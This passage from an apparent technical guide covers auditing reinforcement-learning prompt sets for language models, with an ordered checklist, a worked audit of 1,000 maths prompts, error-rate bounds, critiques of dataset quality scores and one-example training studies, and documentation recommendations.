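Removing the never-solved tasks did not fix the training set. The flawed tasks among them had almost never produced a group with mixed rewards, so the policy had learned very little from them. The sound ones did earn rewards during training, so the filter also removed potentially useful tasks. The flawed tasks that the policy sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the mixed groups, with or without the filter. Training on an audited set of the same size and difficulty improved scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on the harder SWE-bench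 Pro, averaged over three training runs. Replacing the never-solved tasks in the original set gave no improvement on average. These are modest gains from one model, but they support checking the rewards directly instead of relying on pass rates.

Some flawed tasks needed only a clearer description. After the team added missing requirements, the average number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1. One task went from zero successes to seven after the team added a single sentence.

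### An order for the checks

Changing a question, its reference or the verifier can change the pass rate, so difficulty should come late. Rollouts also take the most compute, which is another reason to remove unsuitable prompts first. A sensible order is:

1. Search the original wording for test overlap, then remove duplicates.
2. Remove questions with unsuitable answers or missing material.
3. Rewrite or remove guessable questions, and search the rewrites for test overlap.
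4. Test the verifier on reference answers, equivalent answers and wrong answers.
5. Check the references by comparing collections and using strong models, and have people settle the doubtful cases.
6. Measure pass rates with the policy that will be trained.
7. Recheck the references of prompts that the policy never solves, or on which most rollouts agree on a different answer.
8. Have people review a random sample of the prompts that remain.

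The first five steps don't depend on the policy, so their results can be reused for another model, except for the guessing test, which works best with the policy itself.

Pass rates need regular updates during training, and the verifier needs retesting on fresh rollouts. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They caution that no one has yet shown the same decline for verifiers with reference answers.

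The guessing test is worth repeating if the set still contains questions with few possible answers, since the policy may learn to eliminate options. The policy can also start earning rewards for matching a wrong reference answer that it never matched before, so a sudden rise in a prompt's pass rate is a reason to recheck that prompt. The developer needs to repeat the search for test overlap only after adding a test or changing the prompts, for example by adding hints.

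### A worked audit of 1,000 prompts

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer has 1,000 mathematics prompts and samples 16 rollouts for each prompt that reaches the difficulty check.

| Check | What the developer finds | Action | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test overlap | 30 matches | Remove all | 970 |
| Duplicates | 70 extra copies | Remove all | 900 |
| Answer form | 100 proofs, multi-part questions or missing figures | Remove all | 800 |
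| Guessing | 150 guessable questions | Rewrite 60, remove 90 | 710 |
| Verifier | 40 prompts with faulty verdicts | Fix 30, remove 10 | 700 |
| References | 70 wrong or ambiguous | Correct 40, remove 30 | 670 |
| Pass rate | 200 always solved, 140 never solved | Set both groups aside | 330 |
| Review of never-solved prompts | 35 wrong references | Correct 20, remove 15 | 342 |
| Random sample of 100 | No errors | Keep the set | 342 |

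The last increase comes from the 20 corrected prompts. Their questions haven't changed, so the developer can score the saved rollouts against the corrected references instead of generating new ones. Twelve prompts are sometimes solved and go back into the set, five are always solved, and three are still never solved.

Measuring difficulty after the other checks took 10,720 rollouts (670 questions × 16). Measuring it first would have taken 16,000, plus 960 for the 60 rewritten questions, and would have kept most of the guessable questions that the policy could not solve.

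The developer finishes with 342 prompts to use now and 313 set aside. Of the 313, 108 are too hard for now but might become useful later in training, and the other 205 might suit a weaker model.

The final sample limits how many errors are likely to remain. If a share e of a large set is faulty, a random sample of n prompts contains no faults with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

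$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a sample of 100, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 3% at 95% confidence. Zhu and Kang used the same bound for the model that checked their labels. In a set of 50,000 prompts, that still allows about 1,500 faults. In this example, the limit is slightly lower because the developer reviewed a large part of a small set, so at most eight of the 342 prompts are likely to be faulty.

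The 3% limit holds only if the reviewer notices every fault. If the reviewer misses half of them, the limit becomes about 6%. Finding two faults in the sample also raises the limit to about 6%. Correcting those two does not restore the 3% limit, because similar faults probably remain among the prompts nobody read. The developer should look for the cause, fix it throughout the set and draw a new sample.

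An overall limit can also hide a cluster of errors. If 40 of the 342 prompts have only one or two successes in 16 rollouts, a random sample of 100 will include about 12 of them. Errors tend to collect among hard prompts, so it makes sense to review all 40.

### Scoring whole datasets

Huang and colleagues, whose ATLAS audit traced where public mathematics problems came from, also combined several checks into one quality score for a dataset. Its verifiability component is

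$$V = 0.5\,R_{\text{con}} + 0.3\,(1 - 0.5\,R_{\text{mcq}}) + 0.2\,P_{\text{reuse}}$$

Here R_con is the share of prompts that have the same answer in every dataset where they appear, and R_mcq is the share of multiple-choice questions. P_reuse is a factor that falls when a dataset relies on heavily reused problems. A dataset of only multiple-choice questions loses just 0.15. The leakage component is the share of prompts that do not match a test question.

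To measure learnability, the team trained a model on each original source of problems, then compared its answers on those problems with the starting model's. The comparison puts each problem in one of four categories. To calculate the score, the team multiplied each category's share of the problems by its weight below.

| Category | Starting model | Trained model | Weight for a 1B model | Weight for an 8B model |
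|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Wrong | Wrong | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| 01 | Wrong | Right | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | Right | Right | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The full score, Q, combines these three components with two measures of improvement on MATH-500 after training: the gain in average accuracy over four attempts and the gain in the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts. Both measures also include the learnability score.

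The team used their findings to revise DAPO-Math-17k, a widely used training set. They replaced its leaked problems with open-ended category 01 problems chosen at random from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They compared the result, DAPO++, with five other datasets whose leaked problems had also been removed. Accuracy is the average over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Q, 1.7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Q, 8B |
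|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | – | 18.6% | – |
| OpenR1 | 14.0% | 0.738 | 25.0% | 0.541 |
| DeepScaleR | 14.7% | 0.804 | 26.1% | 0.654 |
| DAPO | 15.0% | 0.909 | 29.3% | 0.746 |
| Skywork | 15.1% | 0.876 | 25.1% | 0.558 |
| DeepMath-103K | 15.4% | 0.895 | 25.1% | 0.598 |
| DAPO++ | 15.7% | 0.878 | 29.6% | 0.754 |

DAPO++ came first with both models, but it led the cleaned DAPO set by only 0.7 points with the smaller model and 0.3 with the larger one. The 0.3-point lead is particularly doubtful because Huang and colleagues elsewhere report 29.6% for the cleaned DAPO set too. The difference between DAPO and the other older datasets is much clearer for the 8B model, at more than three points.

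Q predicted the order of the datasets well for the 8B model, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For the 1.7B model, the correlation was 0.60. Q ranked DAPO first and DAPO++ third for that model, although DAPO came fourth in accuracy.

With only six datasets and 14 tuned coefficients for each model size, even the higher correlation is weak evidence that the score would work on new datasets. For the 8B model, the component based on average MATH-500 gains also had a correlation of 0.94 by itself, so the other components added nothing measurable to the ranking. A developer has to train models before calculating Q, which defeats much of the purpose of predicting a dataset's value.

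Some of the weights are hard to justify. For a 1B model, the score falls when the model learns to solve a problem and rises when it loses that ability. For the 1.7B model the team tested, interpolation makes both weights positive, but a lost problem still counts about eight times as much as a learned one. The categories can also be noisy. If a problem has a 50% pass rate before and after training, and each model answers once, it lands in each category a quarter of the time.

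The separate components are still useful for describing a dataset. A developer can see how many prompts are multiple-choice or overlap with a test set without deciding how to weigh leaked questions against unsolvable problems.

### Evidence against a fixed ranking

The table above shows that the order can change with the model. DeepMath-103K came second for the 1.7B model and tied for fourth for the 8B model. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found similar changes when they ranked individual prompts.

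Researchers scored problems by how strongly each one activated 46 attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. They chose these heads because switching them off harmed the model's predictions more on olympiad problems than on simple arithmetic. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the highest, middle or lowest tenth of 17,186 DAPO problems by score, or on a random tenth.

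The tenth of problems that engaged these heads least beat the random selection by 2.0 points on GSM8K, 2.9 on Minerva (university science questions) and 1.6 on OlympiadBench. But it did 1.6 points worse on the 2024 AIME, so the best selection depended on the test. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the tenth that engaged the heads most did best on most of the tests. When the team selected from a narrower pool of olympiad problems, the method made no clear difference.

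The average reward during training did not identify the best data either. Of the four selections, the lowest tenth gave the 7B model the least reward during training but the best scores on GSM8K and Minerva afterward.

These results don't establish a reliable rule for choosing data by model size. The team trained the larger model five times per selection and the smaller one three times, and scores varied a lot between runs. Choosing problems with 46 random heads also did about as well on GSM8K as choosing the lowest tenth. Still, a ranking that was useful everywhere should have done better across two models from the same family.

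Training on a single prompt shows even more clearly how hard it is to judge a prompt by its properties alone. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem, then repeated this with different problems. One problem raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it.

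Another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, would fail a reference check because its stored answer is 12.8 and the correct value is about 12.7. The starting model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. Training on this problem alone still raised the score by at least 30 points, as did training on nearly every other single problem the team tried. The exceptions included two that the model rarely got right.

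These gains probably came largely from better use of skills the model already had. Wang and colleagues found that learning to present answers properly explained much of the improvement from training on some single problems, and on the full set. Chen and colleagues measured 63.2% for the same untrained model on the same test in a different setup. Rewarding only more varied text, without checking answers, raised the score by 27.4 points.

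*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that one-example training works only when the model is already well suited to the task. On less familiar logic puzzles, models improved at the type of puzzle they practised but not at others. By contrast, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reported that training on one synthetic problem combining several sciences worked better than training on larger datasets across a range of subjects. The other checks are still necessary. A wrong reference in a one-prompt experiment may do little harm if training mainly teaches presentation, but thousands of wrong references can still teach wrong answers.

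A developer who wants to compare two prompt sets should train the intended model on both, with the same number of rollouts and several runs for each. Scores from another model can help the developer decide which sets to try.

### What the documentation should state

Whoever reuses a prompt set needs to know which facts belong to the prompts and which depend on a particular model. For the remainder puzzle, a record might look like this, with illustrative entries:

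| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and changes | Name of the collection and item number; four options removed |
| Reference answer | 23; a person checked it by calculation |
| Verifier | Name, version and settings; accepts one whole number in a box |
| Guessing test | 0 correct in 8 attempts without reasoning |
| Difficulty | 6 correct in 16 rollouts; model checkpoint, temperature, length limit and date |
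| Test overlap | No match; list of tests, their versions and the matching rule |

Li and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers also describe the mixture of sources, the filters, and any model that wrote questions or solutions. Gupta and Joshi ask for the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Publishers can supply the starting rates, but anyone who trains a different model has to measure them again.

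The documentation for the whole set should give the number of prompts removed or changed at each step, and the size and results of the human review. It should also cover how the reviewers chose their sample and whether they could see the stored answers. If the publishers claim that the set improves training, they should give the models, tests and number of runs behind the claim.

Publishing the evidence for each decision also lets others dispute a decision without repeating the whole audit. Zhang and colleagues released their verdict on every SWE-Gym task they audited, along with the test results. Publishing the rejected prompts with the reason for each rejection would also let a developer with a stronger model recover those rejected only for being too hard.
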